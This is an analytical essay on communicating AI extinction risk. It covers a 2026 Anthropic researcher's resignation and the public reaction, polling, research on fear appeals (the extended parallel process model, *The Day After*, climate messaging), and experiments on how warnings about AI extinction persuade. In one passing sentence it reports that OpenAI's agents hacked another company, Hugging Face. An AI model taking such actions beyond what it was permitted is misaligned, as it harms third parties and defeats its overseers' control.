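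Mills contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably" after their stock had vested. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* repeated the contrast but dropped the "presumably" and said that most of the others had cashed out first. Coxon wasn't the first to put money at risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

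Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, although their claim was old. Ball mentions earlier examples, including Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's prophecies, and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares told The Wall Street Journal that the message "never broke containment until now". His publisher told him that he sold more books the day after the resignation than he usually sells in a week.

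Coxon was an unusual messenger because he was an insider who had made a personal sacrifice, and the company he left had a reputation for caution. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, quickly backed him up. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, the kind of admission few advertisements make.

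But Coxon's posts also came at a good time. Over the summer, the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and people were already angry about data centres and worried about their jobs. The film-maker Daniel Roher had released a documentary about the risks of AI in March and was disappointed by its impact, but in the week Coxon resigned, friends and family started calling to ask him about the risks. Roher's experience suggests that audiences had become more receptive since the spring, but it doesn't show how Coxon's posts would have done in March.

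### Attacks on Coxon, and what he could know

Critics questioned both parts of his credibility. On expertise, Ball thought it odd that a junior researcher had started the debate, and called Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers". He conceded that nobody could say this of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

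Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that nonprofits concerned with AI risk had worked with Coxon on his exit to win the regulations they wanted. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. He also said that nobody could manufacture a response like the one he got. He has a fair point about the size of the response, but a planned resignation can also go viral. More importantly, he could have had help with his announcement and still been sincere.

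Some left-leaning critics of AI dismissed Coxon for the opposite reason, as one more person from the industry trying to scare people. The writer at Talking Points Memo partly sympathized but thought this view fit the critics' assumptions too easily. The writer preferred the view of Gary Marcus, who disagreed with Coxon about timing but valued his "firsthand perspective" on how people at the leading labs think.

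Marcus's partial defence works because it treats Coxon as a witness, not a forecaster. Coxon spent three years inside two AI companies, so he knows what his colleagues say and how they work, but he doesn't know from this whether AI will kill everyone. Giving up his shares is good evidence against a reporting bias, in which he would misstate what he believes, but he could still have a knowledge bias picked up from colleagues who all share the same fear.

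Even as a witness, he could offer only limited evidence. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. This is hard to reconcile with his post, which said neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race was itself irresponsible. Admitting that he had not seen such compromises probably gained him some credibility, because it weakened his own case.

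A single resignation is also weak statistical evidence of danger. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 technical staff in total, and each would have a one in a thousand chance per year of quitting with a sincere warning of doom even if there were no danger. The chance that at least one would do so in a given year is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 99%. We would therefore expect such a resignation whether or not the danger is real, so the number of people who resign or speak out is more informative.

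### What the polls found afterwards

In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This included 17% who thought it almost certainly would, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Respondents preferred pausing AI development to continuing it by 48% to 31%. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half of adults in each of the other five countries polled (Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany) also saw at least a moderate risk.

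This result is hard to compare with YouGov's October 2025 poll because the questions were different. In that poll, 53% of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Someone who puts the chance at 15% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and also say that extinction is unlikely. The ten-point gap might come entirely from the wording.

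Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society in both August and September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of the 1,277 adults in the second poll, which ended on 20 September, thought the effect was negative, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The question also wasn't about extinction. In the September poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

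Later polls also found widespread worry. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll in October. None of these figures shows that Coxon changed anyone's mind, because attitudes were already worsening. Gallup (2026) had found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI that year after two years of improving attitudes.

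There is better evidence that Coxon got people to act, though only a few. Jeffrey Ladish's Palisade Research, which is funded mostly by grants, received several individual donations in the two days after the resignation, including one of $40,000. Visits to the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose to more than ten times their usual level. Those jumps were too sudden to be a coincidence. But a counsellor in Detroit who sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats said that a small subset of her friends agreed with her and others thought she was "the weird friend".

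### One sentence and many signatures

Advocates can also make up for the weaknesses of any single messenger by collecting signatures from many kinds of people. A critic can dismiss one signatory as too junior and another as greedy, but it is harder to find a motive shared by professors, company heads, generals and pop stars.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction was 22 words long. The center said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show experts how many others shared their concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. A short statement also gives potential signatories less to disagree with. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a much longer open letter asking for a pause in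 training the most powerful systems. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, had incorporated his own AI company that same month, so critics could easily question his motives.

Because the 2023 statement was a single sentence that proposed no specific action, company heads could sign it without changing anything their companies did. Anyone who already thought their warnings were advertising could see their signatures as advertising too.

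In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another very short statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Bannon and Rice agree on so little that their signatures are more persuasive together than either would be alone. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Without them, the statement lacked the people with the most inside knowledge, but critics had less reason to call it a sales pitch.

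Psychologists have some evidence for this last point. In the 1980s Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that several speakers giving different arguments were more persuasive than one speaker giving them all. The advantage largely disappeared when listeners were told that the speakers had worked as a committee. Signatories of a joint statement endorse the same text, so people can easily see them as a committee unless they obviously come from different places. The comparison is loose, though, because Harkins and Petty's speakers gave arguments and a one-sentence statement contains none.

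Ghaffary reports that in late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. By the statistical reasoning above, 1,000 worried insiders are far better evidence than one. Yet Ghaffary credits Coxon's resignation, about six weeks later, with bringing the conversation to the mainstream.

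## Do frightening messages move people to act or make them turn away?

Psychologists have argued since 1953 about whether scaring people helps to persuade them. That year, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students one of three lectures on tooth decay. The most frightening lecture warned of infections that could cause blindness. A week later, a net 36% of the students who had heard the mildest lecture were following its advice better than before, compared with 8% of those who had heard the most frightening one.

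Most later experiments have found that fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by describing a serious threat to them, do work. The effects are usually small, but tend to be larger when the message also gives people something useful to do. Many health campaigners still believe that scaring people backfires.

### How fear can lead to action or denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the best-known explanation, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In this model, listeners first ask how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems low, they lose interest and don't respond. If it seems high, they become afraid and start to ask whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out (efficacy).

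When a message frightens people, those who believe that its advice would work and that they can follow it will concentrate on the danger and act on the advice. The others are still afraid, but they see no way to reduce the danger, so they reduce their fear instead. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, explains that they distance themselves emotionally from the risk or deny it. They may also decide that the speaker is exaggerating or trying to manipulate them, so a warning can make an advocate less credible just because it leaves the audience feeling helpless.

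Witte thought people switch from dealing with the danger to dealing with their fear when the threat seems greater than their ability to do anything about it. Extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, so advocates need to give their listeners an equally strong sense that they can do something about it.

Suppose a campaigner tells an audience that AI could kill everyone within ten years but doesn't suggest anything they can do about it. Many listeners won't believe it could happen to them, and the model predicts that they will think about something else. Those who do believe it have no way to act on their fear, so they might tell themselves that the scientists will sort it out, that people have always predicted the end of the world, or that the campaigner is a crank.

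Suppose the campaigner adds that a bill before the legislature would require companies to get a licence before training the most powerful systems. Listeners can support it by phoning their representative, whose office counts the calls. Almost everyone will believe they can make a five-minute call. They may still doubt that one call matters, that the bill will pass, or that licences in one country would help if other countries carried on training such systems. The campaigner has to answer these doubts too, because in the model a request that seems pointless is little better than no request.

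### What fear appeals do on average

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) tested these predictions by pooling roughly 100 studies. It found that stronger fear appeals changed people more, but the correlations were small (0.14 for attitudes, 0.11 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour). As predicted, frightening messages changed behaviour most when efficacy was high and produced the most defensive reactions when it was low.

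*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages raised scores on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The average person who got the frightening message therefore scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Witte and Allen's correlations are equivalent to effects of 0.2 to 0.3 on this scale, so the two reviews agree closely.

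| Samples included | Average effect | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 248 |
| Message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Message had no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Message asked people to do something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Message asked for repeated behaviour | 0.21 | 166 |
| Topic was the environment or society | 0.24 | 13 |

Fear appeals that included efficacy statements had effects about twice as large as those that didn't, but messages without them still worked on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that reliably backfired. This contradicts the strongest version of the theory, in which a frightening message does harm if it offers no solution.

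Averages can hide large differences, though. In one of the included experiments, by Wong and Cappella (2009), a frightening anti-smoking message had no effect on smokers' intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a very large effect when it was high (0.81). *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) applied stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. Only six qualified, and in those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, likewise concludes that coping information, especially information that makes people feel capable, promotes protective action more than threatening information does.

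The larger review is therefore good evidence that fear appeals change attitudes and intentions, but weaker evidence that they get people to act when no solution is in sight. It also doesn't show that a frightening message works better than a calm one. When a study had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred a group that got no message, then one that got a neutral message, then one that got a mildly frightening message, so much of the average effect may come from telling people about a danger at all. In the 21 samples that compared high fear with moderate fear, the extra fear made no detectable difference (−0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24). An advocate who has already described a serious danger probably gains little by adding gruesome details.

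Most of these experiments were also about health. The typical message asked people to stop smoking, use condoms or get a screening test, which they could do without anyone else's cooperation. More than half of the samples were university students, for whom the average effect was 0.34. Among the general population it was 0.14, though the difference could be due to chance. Few of these studies tested a situation like that of a voter hearing about a danger that only governments and companies can reduce.

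### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is closer to AI risk, because one person can do very little about it alone. "*Fear Won't Do It*", a 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, drew on two British studies of pictures and symbols. Frightening pictures got people's attention and made climate change seem important, but also made people feel unable to do anything about it. Pictures of ordinary steps, such as saving energy at home, made people feel more capable but made the problem seem less important. Witte's model would predict this trade-off, but the participants reported how the pictures made them feel, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone later did more or less about the climate.

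Two years later Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that dire messages can make people doubt that the danger exists. In their first experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read a news article about global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. Students who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical, but those who read the dire ending became more sceptical if they believed strongly that the world is just. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that the deaths of innocent people contradict this belief, so people who hold it find it easier to reject the science.

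In the second experiment, 45 Americans unscrambled sentences and then watched alarming videos about the climate. Some of them had sentences about the world being fair, and this group became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Both samples were small. The first experiment also can't separate hope from efficacy, because the hopeful article gave readers a solution as well as a better mood. A frightening article that ended with a solution might have worked just as well.

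A far larger experiment shows that the same message can help with one goal and hurt another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and each page they completed paid for a real tree.

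The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten interventions. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. None of the interventions increased tree planting, and those that seemed to reduce it took the longest to complete, so some people may have lost patience. Some of the negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time. They suggest that people who have just read about an enormous problem may feel that planting a tree is futile. Tree planting also had little room to increase, since 53% of the control group planted the maximum of eight.

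The results on policy support matter more to existential-risk advocates than those on tree planting, because advocates want new laws. Having people write a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The gloomy message did not reduce support overall, but it seemed to reduce it among people whose belief in climate change was initially very low to moderate (up to about 65 out of 100). Average belief was almost 86, so these people were a minority. Far more people are unsure about extinction from AI, and if they react in the same way, a frightening message could spread widely online while making the undecided less willing to support regulation.

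In the result on sharing, people agreed to pass on a tip about eating less meat and dairy. Sharing it takes a few seconds, and it tells friends what to do. The result doesn't show that people would also spread the gloomy message. Someone who shares a bare prediction of extinction might spread the fear without the sense that people can do something about it.

Experts aren't good at predicting these results either. In a linked study, researchers asked academics to predict how the interventions would affect Americans. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. Advocates should therefore be wary when a communication expert gives confident advice about what will get people to act.

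### A television film about nuclear war

The most famous frightening message about a global catastrophe is probably *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear war and its survivors in Kansas and Missouri, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) puts the audience at 100 million, out of roughly 234 million Americans. The film didn't show viewers how to prevent such a war. Antinuclear campaigners had already had this problem in their own talks. Jane Wales, executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said her group knew it was time to change its standard speech about the effects of a nuclear attack when a listener interrupted to ask, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

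Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that *The Day After* would make viewers less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because the film created fear without offering a way out. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one and were less keen to survive it. But they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Witte's model would instead predict that people who feel more threatened and less capable turn away.

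Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the publicity and controversy around it, which had made nuclear war a more prominent issue for everyone. The Soviet Union's walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast could also have contributed.

Adams and colleagues (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, largely avoided that problem by doing all their interviews on the evening of the broadcast. They interviewed 510 people across the country before the film and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons did not change, nor did opposition to unilateral disarmament or beliefs about how likely a war was. With samples of this size, they could easily have missed a shift of five points, but they would have detected a dramatic change in public opinion.

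The one clear change after the film *The Day After* helped President Reagan, whose arms build-up many opponents of nuclear weapons blamed for the danger. The share of people who would not name either Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. They also looked at communications to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups after the film, and concluded that it had not mobilised a new campaign against nuclear weapons.

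The film therefore seems to have changed how people felt and what they said they would do, without changing which policies they supported or starting a new movement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Seismic Foundation staff, cites the film as a success at mobilising the public. Of the studies above, it mentions only Schofield and Pavelchak's, whose results on prominence and intentions support part of that claim. The other studies make it hard to believe that the film mobilised many people.

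In an experiment for a University of Connecticut thesis, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a frightening message about nuclear arms increased activism among women but decreased it among men. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better in samples with more women, but the difference was small and they did not find that the appeals backfired among men. The thesis found no effect from watching the film *The Day After*. People who felt they had some control over political events were more likely to watch it, so a frightening film may mostly attract people who already feel able to do something.

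Reagan had far more power to act than the other viewers. He saw the film before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He took it as a reason to maintain a nuclear deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. Antinuclear campaigners would have wanted him to draw a different lesson, but when a message frightens powerful people without proposing a policy, they are left to choose one themselves.

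### Do reminders of death make people stop listening?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it reminds them of their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, people know they will die and would find this unbearable if they thought about it often. They protect themselves by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling they are valuable members of it. If the theory is right, reminders of death make people defend these beliefs more strongly.

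In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something harmless. Everyone then reads one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will more strongly prefer the writer who praised the country. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues covered 277 experiments on reminders of death and found an average correlation of 0.35, well above the effects of fear appeals.

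But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. In Many Labs 4, led by Richard Klein, 17 labs repeated one of the theory's classic studies, published by Greenberg and his colleagues in 1994. Some labs followed advice from the original researchers and others designed their own version. Across 1,550 participants, writing about death made no reliable difference in either kind of lab. Defenders of the theory replied that some labs had recruited fewer people than planned, and that the effect appeared when they analysed only the larger samples from labs that had followed the advice. A separate team then reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include, and mostly found evidence against an effect.

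The failed replication makes the theory a weak basis for advice about AI, though one failure doesn't refute hundreds of experiments. Even if the theory is right, rating an essay about America is very different from rejecting a warning. Someone who values their country or their children more after thinking about death might be more eager to protect them from AI.

*Appealing to Fear* provides a more direct test, because 89 of its 248 samples involved messages that used the word "death". These messages still worked on average. When researchers measured the results on the same day, the average effect was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that didn't. The margins of error overlap slightly, so *Appealing to Fear* treats the two as equally effective. Mentioning death may still weaken a message at first, but the figures don't support the claim that people dismiss such messages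 outright.

The average effect was negative (−0.11) only for messages that mentioned death and also asked people to give up something that made them feel good about themselves, such as tanning. This could easily be chance, since there were only 18 samples. If the effect is real, it is most relevant to AI engineers, who may take a lot of pride in the work that advocates want them to stop.

### When only governments can reduce the risk

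A smoker who wants to avoid lung cancer needs to believe that quitting would help and that they can quit. For a risk that only governments can reduce, people also need to believe that enough others will join in. Suppose a smoker sees a 90% chance that quitting would protect them and a 50% chance that they can quit, which gives a 45% chance of success. Suppose a voter is 95% sure they can phone a politician and 50% sure that an AI treaty would work, but sees only a 10% chance that enough people will phone to get governments to agree to one. The voter's overall chance of success is about 5%, and making the call easier would hardly change it.

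Advocates should therefore say less about how easy the action is and give more evidence that other people are taking it and that governments respond. Some evidence supports this. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that one of the eleven climate interventions, which tried to convince people that collective action works, increased support for climate policy among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. In the Connecticut thesis, people's sense of power over political events directly affected their intentions to act on nuclear arms.

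A survey described in Peace Magazine found that over 82% of respondents felt helpless to stop the arms race. By contrast, 70% of peace activists in a separate study felt they could have an impact. Peace Magazine suggests that activists feel this way because they know how many other people are working for peace, though perhaps only hopeful people become activists.

Frightening messages work better when they ask people to do something once, and this probably applies to existential risk too, since signing a petition or calling an office is a single act. The finding that a moderate amount of fear is enough probably applies as well, although no experiment in that comparison was about the end of humanity. The average effect of 0.29 is much less likely to apply, because it comes mostly from people weighing up their own health. A listener who agrees that AI is dangerous may still reasonably leave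 the problem to someone with more power.

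## Do warnings of extinction from AI persuade the public?

Most research on fear appeals is about health, so advocates and academics have run their own tests on AI. Their results seem to conflict. People who read or hear a warning that AI could wipe out humanity tend to rate the danger somewhat higher afterwards. But when people pick the most compelling of several messages about AI, the ones about extinction come last.

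### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed, and 26% disagreed, with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, in which 1,101 Americans said whether they agreed and why. Researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons given, counting some comments under more than one reason.

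| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that other things mattered more, and the wording of the sentence probably led more people to raise it. Many complained that AI is nowhere near as bad as nuclear war, though someone who thinks so could still want laws against dangerous AI. Others named problems that the sentence leaves out, especially climate change. Younger people were much more likely than older people to say that other things mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%).

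People who said AI was "not yet" dangerous often treated that as enough to settle the question. One, who had written a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, noted that we were still here 39 years later. Another pointed out that they couldn't get Siri to take dictation. Few explained why preparations could wait until AI became dangerous, which suggests that advocates need to argue both that the danger is real and that preparations should start early.

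None of the main reasons for rejecting the statement concerns its signatories' motives. This is mildly reassuring for advocates who worry about their image, but people don't always know or admit why they reject a claim, and a sentence on its own gives them much less to dislike than a speaker on television does.

### How far one warning moves people

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, run in 2023 by a nonprofit that wants the public to know about existential risks. American and Dutch participants read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles. The surveys had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from participants guessing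 what the researchers hoped to hear.

The Observatory also asked people to list the likeliest causes of human extinction before and after a message. On average, 40% of them moved AI up the list or added it. But the Observatory counted people who moved AI down as showing no effect. Some people change their answers when asked the same question twice, so this method would show an effect even if a message did nothing.

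*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Participants estimated the chance of AI causing extinction or severely disempowering humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by just 1.3 percentage points, so counting only the people who raised theirs would overstate the arguments' effect.

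In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 7 raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 didn't change them. That is a very small sample, and AI Impacts calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy". Still, people who hear a warning in real life will often hear someone dispute it soon afterwards, and most tests of these messages don't include a rebuttal.

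Studies report the biggest effects when they ask people directly whether a message changed them. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans read one of four texts, which took about three minutes. When he asked how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks, 79% said it had increased. He found no reliable difference between the texts. Twenty participants were his friends and family. Even the strangers could easily tell what answer he wanted, and someone who was already worried might say "more concerned" to show agreement.

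### Nate Soares at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments from colleagues, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

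The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people gave the same answer both times. The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value, so the median could only move in large jumps. A few people near the middle of the group were enough to move it.

| How much people already knew about the argument | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Kept it the same | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
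|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which fits research showing that credible speakers best persuade people who have no opinion yet. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. But two people are too few to tell, and experts may be harder to persuade in either direction.

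The audience was also unusually sympathetic. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 already agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction aren't typical, and about half of the roughly 180 people in the room did not complete both surveys.

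The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Kestin and Soares calculate that the shifts are thousands of times more likely if the event tended to move people upward than if people were equally likely to move either way. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but attendees may have given the answer that the speaker had just spent an hour defending. Their answers were anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to please him.

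### What better-designed experiments found

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave some people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The 97 people who passed a reading test on the packet ended up with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

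The result was inconclusive for the belief that matters most to advocates, that humans could lose control of AI. The questions about control and testing also differed before and after reading, which might explain some of the change in views on testing. If the change is real, it could be a problem for campaigners who want governments to require safety tests, because people who doubt that tests work have less reason to demand them.

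Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best evidence that extinction warnings change beliefs, because they randomly decided who saw which messages in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

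The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, but participants read only five headlines. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31, which was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The control group read nothing, so we also can't tell whether the warnings had an effect beyond that of reading about AI at all.

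Warnings of extinction seem to make people rate the danger somewhat higher, at least for a few minutes. None of these studies followed people for weeks or recorded whether they later did anything about it.

### The test in which extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey used a MaxDiff test, in which each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

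Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and all three messages about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it did worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons could also kill an enormous number of people, so the scale of a disaster may not be what puts people off. People may find it easier to picture a weapon than a machine that escapes human control. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about abstract dangers, and add that people underestimate exponential growth. They accept that no direct experiments show that these explanations, or one based on thoughts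 of death, apply to AI.

The ranking of six themes rests on only 18 messages, and three better messages about extinction might change it. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it alone pulled the mental health theme below average. The researchers also work for organisations with a professional interest in the results, including the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State. They favoured concrete messages, though a group that plans to spend money on a message also has good reason to find out whether it works.

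Their own focus groups suggest that people may find the winning theme, jobs, very compelling without calling anyone in government about it. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### How a message can rank last and still work

In a MaxDiff test, people pick the best and worst message from each set, so some messages must score badly even if all of them are persuasive. Only a survey experiment with a control group can show the effect of hearing a message compared with hearing none.

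Suppose 40% of people support a law requiring a licence to train the most powerful AI systems. A message about jobs raises support to 50%, and a message about extinction raises it to 44%. If people prefer whichever message persuades them more, they will rank jobs above extinction. They would give the same ranking if the extinction message had lowered support to 36%, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether that message raises or lowers support.

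| | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Support with no message | 40% | 40% |
| Support if both messages help | 50% | 44% |
| Support if the extinction message backfires | 50% | 36% |
| Place in the ranking in either case | First | Last |

A campaigner with a single 30-second advertisement should use the jobs message whether the extinction message raises support by 4 points or lowers it by 4, because the jobs message wins more support in either case. The difference matters when the campaigner has an hour to fill, or when a journalist asks what the worst outcome could be. The extinction message is then worth including if it raises support, but the campaigner has a reason to leave it out if it lowers support.

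The two findings are compatible. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people prefer other messages to warnings of extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read such warnings take the danger slightly more seriously than people who read nothing. A MaxDiff test ranks messages against each other and can't show that one does harm, so it doesn't support Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that building a popular movement around catastrophic risks could be "even counterproductive".

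Hoes and Gilardi's main results don't settle that question either, because they are about beliefs, not support for a law. The 10 points and 4 points in the example also depend on which law the pollster asks about. A message about jobs might add a lot of support for retraining programmes but none for licences. The lowest-ranked message could then be the best one for the law that advocates want.

How compelling people find a message can also be a poor guide to its effect on their beliefs. AI Impacts tested eleven arguments, including a control which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The control ranked third for being "compelling" but third from last for raising people's estimates of the danger. The differences in how compelling the arguments seemed were small, with all eleven averaging between 2 and 3 out of 5, but an argument about music should not have rated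 above most of the arguments about catastrophe.

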